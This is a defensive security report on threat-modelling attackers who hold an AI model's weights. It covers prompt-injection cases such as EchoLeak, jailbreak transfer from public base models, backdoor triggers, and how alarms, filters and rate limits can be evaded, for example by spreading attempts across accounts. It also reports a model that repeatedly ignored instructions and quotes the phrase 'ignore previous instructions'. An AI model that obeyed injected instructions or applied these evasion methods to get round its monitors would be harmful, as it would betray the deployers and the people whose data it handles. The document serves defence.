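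- In Black-Box Optimization, the attacker improves an input by querying the target. This takes more queries and generally works less well, and the victim may be monitoring the API.
- In Black-Box Transfer, the attacker optimises inputs on one or more surrogates, which MITRE calls proxy models, and then uses them on the target. The closer the surrogate is to the target, the more likely the attack is to carry over.

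An attacker may also change an input by hand, guided by whatever they know and by trial and error. MITRE rates this manual method Realized and the other three Demonstrated.

MITRE labels all these crafting techniques as applying to predictive AI only, which leaves a gap for anyone deploying a language model. Prompt injection has its own entry, with three subtypes that differ in how the text reaches the model: the attacker types it in, plants it in material the model will read, or sets it to take effect after some later event. None of the subtypes depends on whether the attacker has the weights.

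A deployer can fill the gap by citing several entries together. Full AI Model Access and Verify Attack (AML.T0042), in which the attacker tests an attack on an offline copy of the model, both apply to generative AI and agents. Together with indirect prompt injection (AML.T0051.001), they describe an adversary who perfects a malicious document in private and then submits it.

### Documented cases of full access

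Researchers have obtained full copies of deployed models several times, but the published cases contain little information about adversaries using a copy to attack a running system. In a March 2025 exercise that MITRE records, researchers from Skyld recovered models from the Google Photos app for Android. Some were unencrypted inside the app. Others were encrypted on disk, and the researchers captured them after the app had decrypted them to run. Encryption in storage failed in the way the previous section described. However, a phone that the attacker owns is much easier to inspect than a server in a government data centre, and MITRE's account ends with the recovery of the models.

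PromptRiskDB's *Full AI Model Access*, a third-party copy of the ATLAS entry, lists three further cases, all exercises. In 2023, researchers at the security company Trend Micro found over 8,000 misconfigured private registries for container images, which are packages of ready-to-run software. The registries held more than 1,000 different AI models that anyone could download without a password. Also in 2023, a researcher set up fake company accounts on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and employees who mistook them for official accounts asked to join. That gave the researcher full access to any models the employees uploaded. A 2021 Microsoft Research study identified 54 mobile apps whose models an attacker could alter to add a backdoor. These cases show how attackers can obtain a model's weights, but the attacks they describe mostly involve tampering with models.

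That list does not include the case closest to a weight theft followed by an attack. In a case about disruption to a Microsoft Azure service, PromptRiskDB describes a team that used a valid account to enter a network, copied out the target model's file and training data, and then used White-Box Optimization to prepare its attack. Because the team also had the training data, it came closer than most thieves would to NIST's strict definition of a white-box attacker. A search for precedents in ATLAS therefore needs to cover White-Box Optimization as well as Full AI Model Access.

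Attackers have also succeeded without the weights. MITRE describes researchers who noticed that Proofpoint's email protection left its model's scores in message headers. They sent many emails through the system, collected the scores and trained a surrogate on them. They used the surrogate to learn which words raised or lowered the score, then wrote malicious emails that got past the real product.

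### A document-triage assistant

Suppose a licensing authority uses an AI assistant to sort the documents that applicants send through a web form. The assistant summarises each document, marks how urgent it is and puts it in a team's queue. It can also open case files and send acknowledgement emails. The authority built the assistant by fine-tuning an open-weight model on 20,000 old documents. One filter checks incoming documents for prompt injection, and another checks outgoing emails for personal data.

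To write the knowledge line, the authority lists the parts of the system and asks who could know each one, including people outside its control.

| Component | Who could know it | Entry in the threat model |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Administrators, the hosting company and anyone who has copied the file. The original model is public. | Known |
| System prompt | The people who wrote it, contractors, and anyone who gets the assistant to repeat it | Known |
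| Tools | Developers, staff and readers of contract documents. Applicants see the emails. | Functions and permissions known, credentials secret |
| Filters | The vendor, its other customers, and applicants who notice what gets through | Known, with working copies |
| Fine-tuning data | Caseworkers, applicants (their own documents only), and a weight thief who extracts some of it | Partly known |
| Logs | Security staff, administrators and the hosting company | Not known, unless the thief reached them too |

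The adversary may learn the system prompt even if the authority tries to keep it secret, so some of these entries may be less pessimistic than they look. Vassilev and colleagues cite researchers who extracted more than 60% of prompts from certain combinations of model and dataset. The researchers used a small, fixed set of queries, such as asking the model to repeat every sentence in the conversation. This would be harder here because applicants cannot chat with the triage assistant, but an injected instruction could make the assistant put its prompt in an email. Contractors may also have the text on file.

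The entry for filters follows from how much outsiders can learn about a commercial product. In another MITRE case, researchers studied the security company Cylance's malware detector through public talks and patent filings. They then turned on detailed logging in their own copy of the software, which exposed how it scored files, and discovered a second model that could overrule the first. They got malware past the detector by adding features of known good files to it. An adversary with copies of both the triage model and its filter could search for one document that fools both. Vassilev and colleagues warn that filters built on language models can fail on the same inputs as the models they monitor, so this may be easier than it sounds.

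A thief knows only part of the fine-tuning data because extraction is incomplete. Extraction tends to work better when the thief already has specific details, such as an applicant's name and the date of a letter.

With the table filled in, the authority can write its statement:

> The adversary wants a favourable decision on an application or wants other applicants' data. They have the assistant's fine-tuned weights and architecture, and can run, study and alter a private copy for as long as they like. They know the system prompt, the assistant's tools and what each tool may do, and they have working copies of both filters. The only fine-tuning data they have is the documents they sent in and any others they can extract from the weights. They can submit documents through the public form and read the emails they receive. They cannot alter the deployed model, read its logs or use its credentials.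 The authority can replace every credential within an hour.

An assessor can check each sentence of this. They could ask for a drill to see whether replacing the credentials takes an hour, or ask whether the server that held the weights also held the logs. They could also read an acknowledgement email. If it names the queue the document went to, the adversary learns the result of every live attempt, much as the researchers did from Proofpoint's headers.

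The statement excludes the credentials from what the adversary has because the authority can change them quickly, in keeping with Kerckhoffs's principle. An adversary with the credentials could open the case files without deceiving the model, which would make the exercise pointless. It would still make sense to plan for stolen credentials, but as a separate attack.

If the authority had written only "external attacker, black-box", its staff could have counted the secrecy of the prompt and filters as protection, and could have tested the assistant without giving the testers any of the items in the table. The longer statement specifies exactly what the people who later run adaptive tests should receive.

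The authority should revise the statement when the facts change. If it replaces a filter with one it has built itself, it might reasonably assume that the adversary knows the design but has no working copy. If an investigation finds that an intruder reached the log server, the authority should assume that the adversary also has the logs and can see from them which earlier attempts staff noticed.

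### The cost of assuming the worst

A budget holder could object that few attackers will have the weights of a licensing authority's triage assistant, and that planning for such an attacker everywhere takes money from more ordinary security work. The records give this objection some support. MITRE rates manual changes to inputs as Realized but full model access only as Demonstrated. Vassilev and colleagues cite a paper titled "Real attackers don't compute gradients".

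Attackers may also find easier routes. In EchoLeak, an attack that MITRE records as an exercise, researchers emailed hidden instructions to a Microsoft 365 Copilot user. When Copilot later retrieved the email, it gathered sensitive data and leaked it, even though the user had not opened the message. The attack got past Copilot's defences against prompt injection, and Copilot's access to data and ability to send it out were as much at fault as the model. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw, and there is no evidence that criminals used it.

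However, the shortage of real incidents is weaker evidence than it looks. Work on an offline copy is hard to detect, as MITRE notes, so the records may be missing some thefts. Attackers also don't need to be researchers, because they may be able to get ready-made code for known attacks. Black-box attacks are the most practical kind only while attackers lack better access, and they have that access once a model's weights are public.

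The objection also treats an assumption about knowledge as if it were a decision to spend. Writing down that the adversary has the weights costs almost nothing. How much to spend on that account depends on the extra loss the weights would cause, which a deployer can estimate roughly as

extra expected loss per year = w × n × (q₁ − q₀) × L

Here w is the chance that an adversary has the weights, n is the number of serious attacks they would make in a year, q₀ is the chance that one attack succeeds without the weights, q₁ is the chance that one succeeds with them, and L is the loss from one success.

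Suppose w is 10%, n is 2, and having the weights raises the chance of success from 10% to 40%. If the worst result is a document in the wrong queue, costing £500, the extra expected loss is £30 a year, which the authority can accept. If a deceived assistant could send out a case file, costing £500,000, the extra expected loss is £30,000 a year. For a public model used without changes, w is 1, and these losses rise to £300 and £300,000 a year. These inputs are invented, and q₀ and q₁ are hard to know before testing, but the losses differ so much that even rough guesses would rank the two systems correctly.

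Assuming an informed adversary can also save some analysis. An adversary with both query access and the weights can do anything an outsider can do with queries alone, so a safeguard that holds against the first also holds against the second. The deployer then doesn't have to argue about how much each possible attacker has found out.

NIST gives no figure for how much risk to accept, which Vassilev and colleagues deliberately leave out because it depends on the application. For a low-stakes system, a deployer could write one line stating that it assumes the adversary knows the weights, that it accepts the risk, and which official accepted it. The full component table is worth completing when outsiders can supply input to the model and a mistake could expose data or change a decision about a person.

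## Checking whether the model is already public

An adversary doesn't have to steal a model that anyone can download. If the deployer fine-tunes a public model before using it, adversaries can download the original (the base model) but not the fine-tuned version. A deployer therefore needs to know which base model its system contains, but suppliers don't always advertise this.

### Open models in government and defence

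In November 2024 Meta opened Llama, its family of open-weight language models, to US national security work. Meta's acceptable use policy forbids military and espionage projects, but NDTV reported that the company made an exception for more than a dozen US agencies and contractors, including Lockheed Martin, Booz Allen Hamilton and Palantir. Lockheed Martin (2024) announced that it had built Llama into LMText Navigator, a tool that processes large amounts of data from many sources on the company's own premises. Running the tool there protects the data, but the underlying model's weights are still public.

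Meta's exception changed who was allowed to use Llama for defence but did not change who could obtain it. *Meta is making Llama accessible to U.S. agencies and contractors* (Bhaskar, 2024) mentions a Reuters report that China had used an older, 13-billion-weight Llama to build a model for potential military use. U.S. and Chinese developers were thus working with the same family of models.

OpenAI's gpt-oss and Nvidia's Nemotron are also open-weight families that a department can run on a classified or disconnected network. Nvidia made some Nemotron models, such as Llama-3.1-Nemotron, by training Llama further. If a contractor fine-tunes one of those, an adversary can prepare attacks on either the public Nemotron model or the public Llama model it was built from.

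By late 2026 Congress was more concerned about Chinese models. On 20 November the chairmen of two House committees published a report on American companies that build products on these models. The investigation examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). These are commercial users, but a government department may buy software from companies that also build on Chinese models.

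### Why a department might choose open weights

The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* lists several benefits of open-weight models that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) recognises. Users can host a model privately, so no data goes back to its developer. They can customise it and cut costs, and no provider can change it or shut it down. Private hosting also lets a government run the model where there is no outside connection, such as on a classified network. The deployer can inspect the files and test them for as long as it likes, knowing that it will run the same model it tested.

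The saving is less certain than the other benefits. The weights are free, but a deployer still has to pay for the hardware and staff to run them. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025) reports that one American model cost 35% less on average than the Chinese company DeepSeek's best model for similar performance on 13 benchmarks. The deployer may also get a less capable model. When NIST evaluated DeepSeek V4 in 2026, it estimated that the best Chinese models tended to be about eight months behind the best American ones. The gap can be smaller on particular tasks. The Decoder reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old American model on AISI's narrow cybersecurity tasks.

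Deployers may value a model that never changes, but the security drawback is that an adversary's copy stays current. When a company updates a hosted model, it may spoil a prepared attack without knowing that the attack existed.

This matters more if the adversary can get text in front of the model. A disconnected assistant that reads only documents written by cleared staff is hard for an adversary to reach, so the benefits of open weights may easily outweigh the exposure. Disconnection helps less if the assistant reads captured or intercepted documents, since the adversary may have written them.

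### Finding the base model

The House chairmen warn that a developer can download a model, adapt it, rename it and put it into another product without disclosing where it came from. A story on Slashdot reports that Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports NIST's observation that, by some measures, modified Chinese models on public repositories outnumber the contributions of the major American providers combined.

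The easiest check is to ask the supplier which published weights, if any, its training started from, and which version. Asking whether the model is proprietary isn't enough, because a supplier may truthfully say yes if it owns the fine-tuned version. The contract can require the supplier to answer in writing and to give notice before it changes the base model. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that one of the House report's 12 recommendations is an AI bill of materials, which would list a system's components. A department can ask for such a list without waiting for the recommendation to be adopted.

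A deployer that holds the model files can check the answer itself. Models usually come with a configuration file that gives the number of layers, their width and the size of the vocabulary. If these match a public model, the deployer can download that model and compare the weights directly. One measure is the cosine similarity of two matching blocks of weights, a and b, each written out as a long list of n numbers:

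similarity = (a·b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a·b is the sum of the products of matching weights, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the two lists (the square root of the sum of squares). Two unrelated lists of n weights usually have a similarity of about 1/√n in size, which is about 0.0002 for a block of 4,096 by 4,096 weights. Fine-tuning usually moves weights only slightly. If it moved them by 5% of their length in an unrelated direction, the similarity would still be 0.999.

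A value that high is strong evidence that the models share an origin, but a low one doesn't prove that they are unrelated. Anyone can renumber a neural network's internal units, together with their connections, without changing its outputs. The two lists would then no longer line up, and the measured similarity would drop sharply.

If the supplier hosts the model, the deployer has less evidence to work with. Families of language models differ in how they divide text into tokens. If the service reports token counts, the deployer can send it a few hundred unusual strings and compare the counts with those from public models. A close match suggests a family, although unrelated developers sometimes use the same method. Asking the model what it is isn't conclusive, because a model trained on another model's outputs may give that model's name.

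If none of this gives a clear answer, it is safer to assume in the threat model that the base model is public. The deployer can correct this later if the supplier produces evidence that it is not.

### What fine-tuning keeps private

Fine-tuning adds a change, Δ, to the base weights:

fine-tuned weights = base weights + Δ

An adversary who has only the public model lacks Δ, the data that produced Δ, and everything the deployer keeps outside the weights, such as the system prompt. Under NIST's definitions, this adversary and the weight thief are both gray-box attackers, but this adversary knows less.

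The private change can be small. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common method, the developer leaves the base weights fixed and trains two thin blocks of numbers whose product is Δ. For a base block of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, the thin blocks might measure 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096. Together they hold 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% of the 16.8 million in the base block, which the adversary can download.

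The small file still deserves protection, partly because a stolen Δ reveals more when the base is public. A thief can run the base and the fine-tuned version and compare the probability each gives to a sentence. Both give common phrases a high probability. If the base gives a sentence a probability of one in a billion and the fine-tuned version gives it one in a thousand, the sentence is probably in the deployer's data or resembles something in it.

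### How well attacks carry over

Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *One Leak Away*, measured how much protection a secret Δ gives against jailbreaks. They fine-tuned each of eight public chat models on five public datasets, covering general instructions, programming and school mathematics. The models had 7 to 13 billion weights and came from families including Llama, Qwen, Gemma and DeepSeek. Their attacker has the base model's weights and knows that the target derives from that model, but never queries the target or sees its outputs.

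The researchers used 100 harmful requests. For each one, the attacker looks for extra text that makes the base model comply, then tries the same prompt on the fine-tuned version. A prompt counts as a transfer only if it works on both models, so

transfer rate = prompts that work on both models / all prompts tried

One older method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), finds the extra text with the guided search described earlier. It looks for text that makes the model more likely to begin its answer with an agreeable phrase such as "Sure, here is".

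The researchers' own method, Probe-Guided Projection (PGP), looks for weaknesses that survive fine-tuning:

1. The attacker finds prompts that jailbreak the base model.
2. They fine-tune several copies of the base on data of their own and record which prompts still work.
3. They train a linear classifier to predict this from the base model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes between input and output. For Llama 2 7B the prediction was right about 75% of the time or more from roughly the fifteenth layer onwards.
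4. They replace, insert, delete and reorder words in new prompts, and keep the changes that push the hidden states towards both a jailbreak and a successful transfer.

For each target, the attacker used the four other fine-tuned versions of the same base model as practice copies. The table gives average success rates for five of the eight families.

| Base model | Best attack made without this base | GCG on the base | PGP on the base | GCG on the fine-tuned model itself |
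|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 25.4% | 9.4% | 62.6% | 29.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.0% | 12.4% | 75.8% | 34.8% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 19.0% | 17.2% | 89.0% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 19.2% | 30.0% | 86.2% | 59.0% |
| Gemma 7B | 14.2% | 24.4% | 67.2% | 65.0% |

Keeping the fine-tuned weights secret helps a good deal against GCG. Across all eight families, an attacker working from the base model succeeded between about a third and a little over half as often as one with the fine-tuned weights. Secrecy helps much less against PGP, which succeeded between 62.6% and 89.0% of the time without those weights and even beat GCG attacks made with full access to the target. That comparison favours the newer method, though, and a thief could also run PGP on the fine-tuned model, so stealing Δ could still help an attacker.

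PGP's success rate varied only modestly with how the model had been adapted. It worked 66% to 85% of the time on models fine-tuned with LoRA. Further training on human preferences, which developers use to make models refuse harmful requests, lowered that rate by 5 to 13 percentage points, to between 54% and 76%. Storing the weights at lower precision to save memory had little effect.

Hiding which base model was used is also a weak defence. When Tan and colleagues built attacks using the wrong base model, the success rate usually fell, but it still exceeded 60% for many combinations of source and target model. Attacks built using Llama 2 13B, the weakest source, had an average success rate of about 37% against models from other families. An adversary who is unsure of the base model can also prepare attacks using several candidates.

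The researchers tested a defence, PGP-Guard, that targets the link between the two models. Before fine-tuning, the deployer uses a secret key to renumber the base model's internal units and rescale parts of its attention layers. The altered base gives exactly the same outputs, but fine-tuning starts from different weights. In four model families, this cut PGP's success rate from 67–89% to 18–31%. Renumbering alone should not affect ordinary fine-tuning, which treats every unit alike, so the benefit presumably comes from the rescaling. A deployer would want to confirm the result on its own model. The researchers also acknowledge that someone who has the protected weights could approximate the key, and a new key requires fine-tuning again. The defence therefore suits a deployer whose base model is public and whose Δ is still secret.

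These results may not carry over to government systems, because the models tested are small by current standards and a jailbreak is a different attack from hijacking an agent through prompt injection. Even so, a department should not assume that fine-tuning on its own case files has removed the base model's weaknesses. It can check by trying attacks that work on the base model against its own version.

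A public contest provides some evidence on hijacking. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts against 13 leading models and beat every model at least once. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from NIST's AI centre (then called CAISI), reports that attacks which beat the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the less robust ones, but not the other way round. The contest compared separate models, not a base model with its descendants. If the same pattern holds within a model family, a deployer's fine-tuning would make attacks on the base model more likely to carry over if it weakened the model's resistance.

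### NIST's tests of Chinese models

The choice of base model also affects how easily an attacker can hijack the finished system. In the September 2025 evaluation, NIST's centre compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on the American frontier models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. In a simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and leaked users' login details. Under a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

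The result does not apply to every Chinese open-weight model. In July 2026, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* judged that model probably more robust to hijacking than other open-weight models. The evaluators downloaded the weights and ran GLM-5.2 as an agent with simulated email, calendars and documents. They had 31 public attacks and four malicious tasks, and could plant an attack in any of the three kinds of data. For each combination of task and data type, they chose the attack that worked best on one set of scenarios and measured it on another, to imitate an attacker who had practised. None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

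Attacks tailored to the model were more successful than public ones. When an automated system tried successive attacks, GLM-5.2 held out better than other open-weight models but not as well as closed American ones. This test covered one malicious task and one way of delivering the attack, so it supports only a rough ranking. The evaluators reached the American models through cloud services, which don't give users gradients, so a search that treats all the models alike can't use everything an adversary with GLM-5.2's weights would have. A deployer should treat the perfect score against public attacks as a minimum standard, because it doesn't show how well the model would resist an informed adversary.

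Many of the later evaluations instead measure how much a model would help someone carry out a cyberattack. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) found that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. It also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting such work. A department cannot tell from either finding how easily a malicious document would deceive an assistant built on Kimi K3.

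The tests of Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, are partly of this kind. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, used simple techniques to get past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, a competitor, and were testing whether the model would help an attacker. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security firm Irregular found GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once. In separate tests, Irregular found that the model repeatedly ignored instructions. A deployer may care more about this result, because an agent that ignores its instructions can cause harm even when nobody is attacking it.

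### When the adversary built the model

An adversary who downloads a model can search it for existing weaknesses. If the adversary built the model, they could also have added weaknesses during training, such as a backdoor that a secret phrase triggers. They also know how they trained the model and what their own tests found, which a downloader may not.

Testing can't rule out such a phrase. If it is five tokens long and the model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵ possibilities. A tester who tried a billion every second would need more than 300 million years to get through them. Fine-tuning may not remove the hidden behaviour either, since the deployer's data is unlikely to contain the phrase.

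NIST's hijacking results show that outsiders can easily deceive DeepSeek's models. That could reflect weaker safety training, and it doesn't show that anyone planted a hidden trigger. NIST also found that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models did. This is a reason to care who trained a model that drafts briefings, but it isn't evidence of a hidden trigger either.

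The House chairmen are mainly concerned about who builds the models. They began their investigation in April 2026, took documents and briefings from the three companies, and consulted AI developers, security executives and federal agencies. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) lists the models' origin, data, training and possible unauthorised distillation among the subjects investigated. It found that Chinese models' behaviour and security can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. The chairmen compare the models to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace, and argue that a model is harder to trace because models derived from it have other names.

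According to Smalley, they recommend barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, evaluating them systematically, and building an American open-weight alternative. The ban would reduce the risk of sabotage by a Chinese developer if officials could identify models derived from Chinese ones. But it would not reduce what an adversary can learn, because anyone in Beijing could download the American alternative too. A department that replaced a Chinese base model with Llama or gpt-oss would still need to assume that its adversaries had the base weights.

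A ban on deploying Chinese models would not stop attackers from using them either. The chairmen cite public reports that whoever breached several large South Korean financial institutions in September and October 2026 used a Chinese testing tool powered by a DeepSeek model. They add that anyone can remove the safeguards from Z.ai's latest open model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

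### Open weights in the agencies' guidance

NIST's classification of attacks comes closest to treating open weights as a reason to assume a better-informed attacker, in its remark about ready white-box access. It describes the danger but gives deployers no guidance on how to respond. NSA's 2024 deployment guidance also applies to downloaded models, but its advice on weights is about theft. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI warns that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards. This concerns misuse of the attacker's own copy, not attacks on the deployer's.

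A deployer can fill the gap in its own threat model. For the licensing authority's triage assistant, the entry for weights could read: "The adversary has the base model and has practised on fine-tuned copies of it. We assume they also have our fine-tuned version." The first sentence is true of any public base model, however good the authority's security is. The second is a precaution, which the authority could relax for a low-stakes system if few people had access to the fine-tuned weights and attacks developed on the base model failed against the fine-tuned version in testing.

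## Which controls still work once the weights are known

A deployer that assumes its adversary has the weights cannot rely equally on every control the agencies recommend. Some controls work because the attacker does not have the model, so a theft or a public release removes most of their value. Others work because the attacker has to experiment on the live system, where staff can see failed attempts. The rest work equally well against someone who has the model and has practised on it for months.

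The agencies do not sort their advice by whether it still works once an attacker has the weights. In its 2024 guidance, NSA recommends alerts for repeated queries in the same list of operating practices as access control. A private copy of the model helps an attacker avoid the alerts but not get past a login.

| Control | Relies on | What is left when the attacker has the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal API output | Secrecy | Hides the results of filters and other parts outside the weights |
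| Secret system prompt | Secrecy | Makes practice less accurate until the prompt leaks |
| Rate limits on queries | Live experiments | Slow down an attacker whose practised attack needs adjusting |
| Alerts for repetitive or "oracle-style" queries | Live experiments | Catch some attackers who practised on an inaccurate mock-up |
| Prompt-injection filters | Live experiments | Work until the attacker has a copy or a good imitation of the filter |
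| Input validation, free text | Live experiments | The same as for filters |
| Input validation, fixed formats | Neither | Nearly everything |
| Network isolation | Neither | Nearly everything, except over permitted connections |
| Access control | Neither | Nearly everything, except against people entitled to send input |
| Human approval | Neither | Most of it, if the reviewer can see the real action |

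Most attackers will not have the weights, so a deployer has good reason to keep all of these controls. But when the deployer has to show that a system would withstand an informed adversary, it can give full credit only to controls that don't depend on secrecy or on attackers having to test their attacks on the live system.

### Controls that rely on secrecy

An API that returns the minimum data makes it harder for outsiders to reconstruct a model from its answers. In the British code of practice, DSIT similarly asks developers to check that outputs do not let users reverse engineer "non-public aspects of the model or the training data". An adversary who has the weights can read every score and probability on their own machine, so leaving them out of API responses achieves little against that adversary.

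The API can still hide the behavior of everything outside the weights. Suppose the licensing authority's web form replies "blocked by security filter" to some documents and "received" to others. The adversary can use those replies to train an imitation of the filter, as researchers did with Proofpoint's scores. If the form replies "received" to every document, the replies reveal nothing about the filter. But then an honest applicant whose document the filter blocks by mistake won't find out, so staff have to check the blocked documents.

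A system prompt can stay secret after the weights are stolen if the deployer stores it separately, and the deployer can rewrite it in minutes. The adversary then has to guess the prompt when practising attacks. This gives limited protection, because they can write twenty plausible prompts for a document-sorting assistant and keep only the attacks that work under most of them. Hiding the names of the assistant's tools helps even less, because an injected instruction can ask in ordinary language for an email to be sent, and the model will pick the right tool.

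The UK NCSC also advises caution about revealing which open model a system uses, and recommends that organisations review marketing material, privacy policies and research papers before publishing them. Tan and colleagues' results suggest that hiding the base model is a weak defence, but a review also stops staff from publishing details of the filters and the prompt. Those details are more useful to someone who already has the weights, because the mock-up lacks them.

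### Controls that rely on live experiments

In security, an oracle is a system that answers an attacker's questions, such as whether an input worked. NSA's 2024 guidance recommends watching for "high frequency or repetitive inputs" and alerting administrators to "oracle-style" attempts. *Artificial intelligence prompt injection*, from the Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man, also recommends alerts for repeated attempts to override a model's instructions.

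*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an NCSC blog post by David C, gives the clearest reasoning for such alerts. He expects that an attacker will probably "have to hone their attack", so failed tool or API calls could reveal it early. This is sound advice against an attacker who has to refine the attack on the live system, but an adversary with a private copy of the model does most of the refining there, where the deployer can't see the failures.

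Rate limits have the same weakness. DSIT recommends them to developers who offer an API to outsiders, to limit reverse engineering and attempts to poison a model rapidly. An adversary who has the weights doesn't need to reverse engineer the model, and inputs can poison a model only if it keeps learning from them. DSIT acknowledges that some of the code's provisions for developers are "less applicable" to open-source models, and this use of rate limits is likely one of them.

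A limit on queries also slows trial and error, but the delay is only proportional to the number of attempts the attacker needs. If the authority accepts five documents a day from each applicant, an attacker who needs 200 attempts takes 40 days, while one who needs two finishes on the first day.

### An alarm set at 20 failures

The value of an alarm depends on how often an attempt succeeds. If each attempt has an independent chance p of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

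1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose the authority's alarm goes off at the twentieth failed attempt, and staff then lock the attacker out immediately. The attacker beats the alarm only if at least one of the first 20 attempts succeeds, so k is 20. For an attacker who has no copy and a 0.5% chance on each attempt, the calculation is

1 − 0.995²⁰ = 9.5%

The table compares this attacker with two who have the weights. One practised with a wrong guess about the system prompt and filters, and the other with an accurate mock-up of the whole system. All the success rates are invented.

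| Attacker | Chance per attempt | Average attempts needed | Success before an alarm at 20 failures | Success before an alarm at 3 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No copy of the model | 0.5% | 200 | 9.5% | 1.5% |
| Has the weights, guessed the rest badly | 5% | 20 | 64.2% | 14.3% |
| Has the weights and an accurate mock-up | 50% | 2 | over 99.99% | 87.5% |

The alarm stops about nine in ten attacks by the attacker who has no mock-up, but only about one in a million by the attacker who has an accurate one.

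Lowering the threshold to three failures still leaves the best-prepared attacker with an 87.5% chance of succeeding before the alarm goes off. That figure may be somewhat too high, since attempts that fail for the same reason are not independent. But half of this attacker's first attempts succeed, and no failure threshold can stop those. A very low threshold also wastes staff time. If the authority receives 1,000 honest documents a day and 1% of them cause a failed tool call, an alarm on every failure would go off ten times a day.

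The best reason to keep the alarm is that it works against an attacker who has guessed the deployer's prompt and filters badly. With a threshold of three failures, it stops that attacker about 86% of the time. The deployer can therefore make the alarm more useful by keeping the prompt and filters private and changing them occasionally, so that an outsider's mock-up goes out of date.

Real alarms will usually do worse than the table suggests, because they don't count every failure. If the authority counts failures separately for each account, someone with ten accounts can make 19 attempts from each without setting off the alarm. Those 190 attempts give even the attacker with no copy a 61% chance of success. Some failures are also hard to notice, because when the model ignores an injected instruction, staff see what looks like an ordinary document correctly sorted. If staff notice only one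 failure in four, they reach the twentieth after about 80 attempts, which give the attacker with no copy a 33% chance of success.

David C suggests that deployers consider logging the model's full inputs and outputs as well as its tool use. This would let investigators find failures that nobody noticed at the time, including any that an attacker spread over several accounts.

### Watching for success

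The effects of a successful attack can also trigger alerts. Such alerts work better against a practised attacker, who may never fail but still has to make the assistant do something it shouldn't. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with NSA, CISA and the British, Canadian and New Zealand cyber security centres, recommends comparing an agent's behaviour with rules or its usual pattern. Unusual behaviour can then trigger an alert or pause the agent. If the triage assistant normally opens one case file per document, the authority could pause it whenever it tries to open a second.

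The adversary can try to make the harmful action look normal, and can rehearse that too if they know what normal activity looks like. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that when an attacker misuses a trusted agent, the audit logs appear legitimate because the agent itself performed the actions. They recommend several independent monitoring systems that check the agent's reports against system logs. They also advise running agents where they can't write to the logs, so that a deceived agent can't erase the evidence.

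A rate limit is more useful here if it applies to the agent's actions. If staff take four hours to notice that someone has hijacked the assistant, and it can open 500 case files an hour, it may expose 2,000 files. A limit of five an hour reduces this to 20. The limit holds however well the attacker has practised, so it doesn't depend on keeping the weights secret or on the attacker needing to experiment on the live system. The directorate and its partners similarly suggest rate limits to interrupt long-running tasks and disrupt malicious workflows.

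Someone has to be able to act quickly on an alert. NSA's 2024 guidance calls for a way to block a suspicious user immediately or, in a major incident, to disconnect all inbound connections to the model. Blocking the user helps less if the adversary can take a document it has tested on its own copy of the model and resubmit it under another name, so the authority might need to close the form until it has found the document and understood how it worked.

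### Filters and input validation

The agencies expect only limited protection from filters. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend prompt-injection filters and checks on the meaning of inputs, but say that input controls only "partially mitigate" many common risks. David C is wary of filters that block known bad phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", because an attacker can rephrase an instruction in infinitely many ways. He advises buyers to beware of any product whose maker claims it can stop prompt injection.

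An attacker without a copy of the filter has to try phrasings on the live system until one works, and those attempts can trigger alerts. An attacker who has bought the same filter product can search privately. A thief who has only the model can test attacks on it privately, but a filter they knew nothing about may still block them. The deployer can't measure this benefit by testing the filter against people who have never seen it.

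Adding filters helps less when the adversary has copies of them. If three filters each independently let through 10% of malicious documents, only one document in 1,000 gets past all three. But an adversary with copies can have a program test 1,000 variants offline overnight, then submit one that passes. The directorate also suggests having a second agent check each new task against policy before the first carries it out. This has the same weakness, especially if both agents run on the stolen model.

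Automated checks can also make the wrong decision on their own. Simon Willison describes on his blog an attack in which a classifier that vetted a coding agent's commands let the agent start a malware process. When the agent detected the problem and tried to stop the malware, the classifier blocked the command.

DSIT suggests monitoring the internal states of AI systems where this would help with security. An adversary who has the weights can calculate the same internal states from the same inputs, but may not know which patterns the deployer treats as suspicious. The monitor therefore remains useful against this adversary as long as its detection rule stays private, and the deployer can change the rule without retraining the model.

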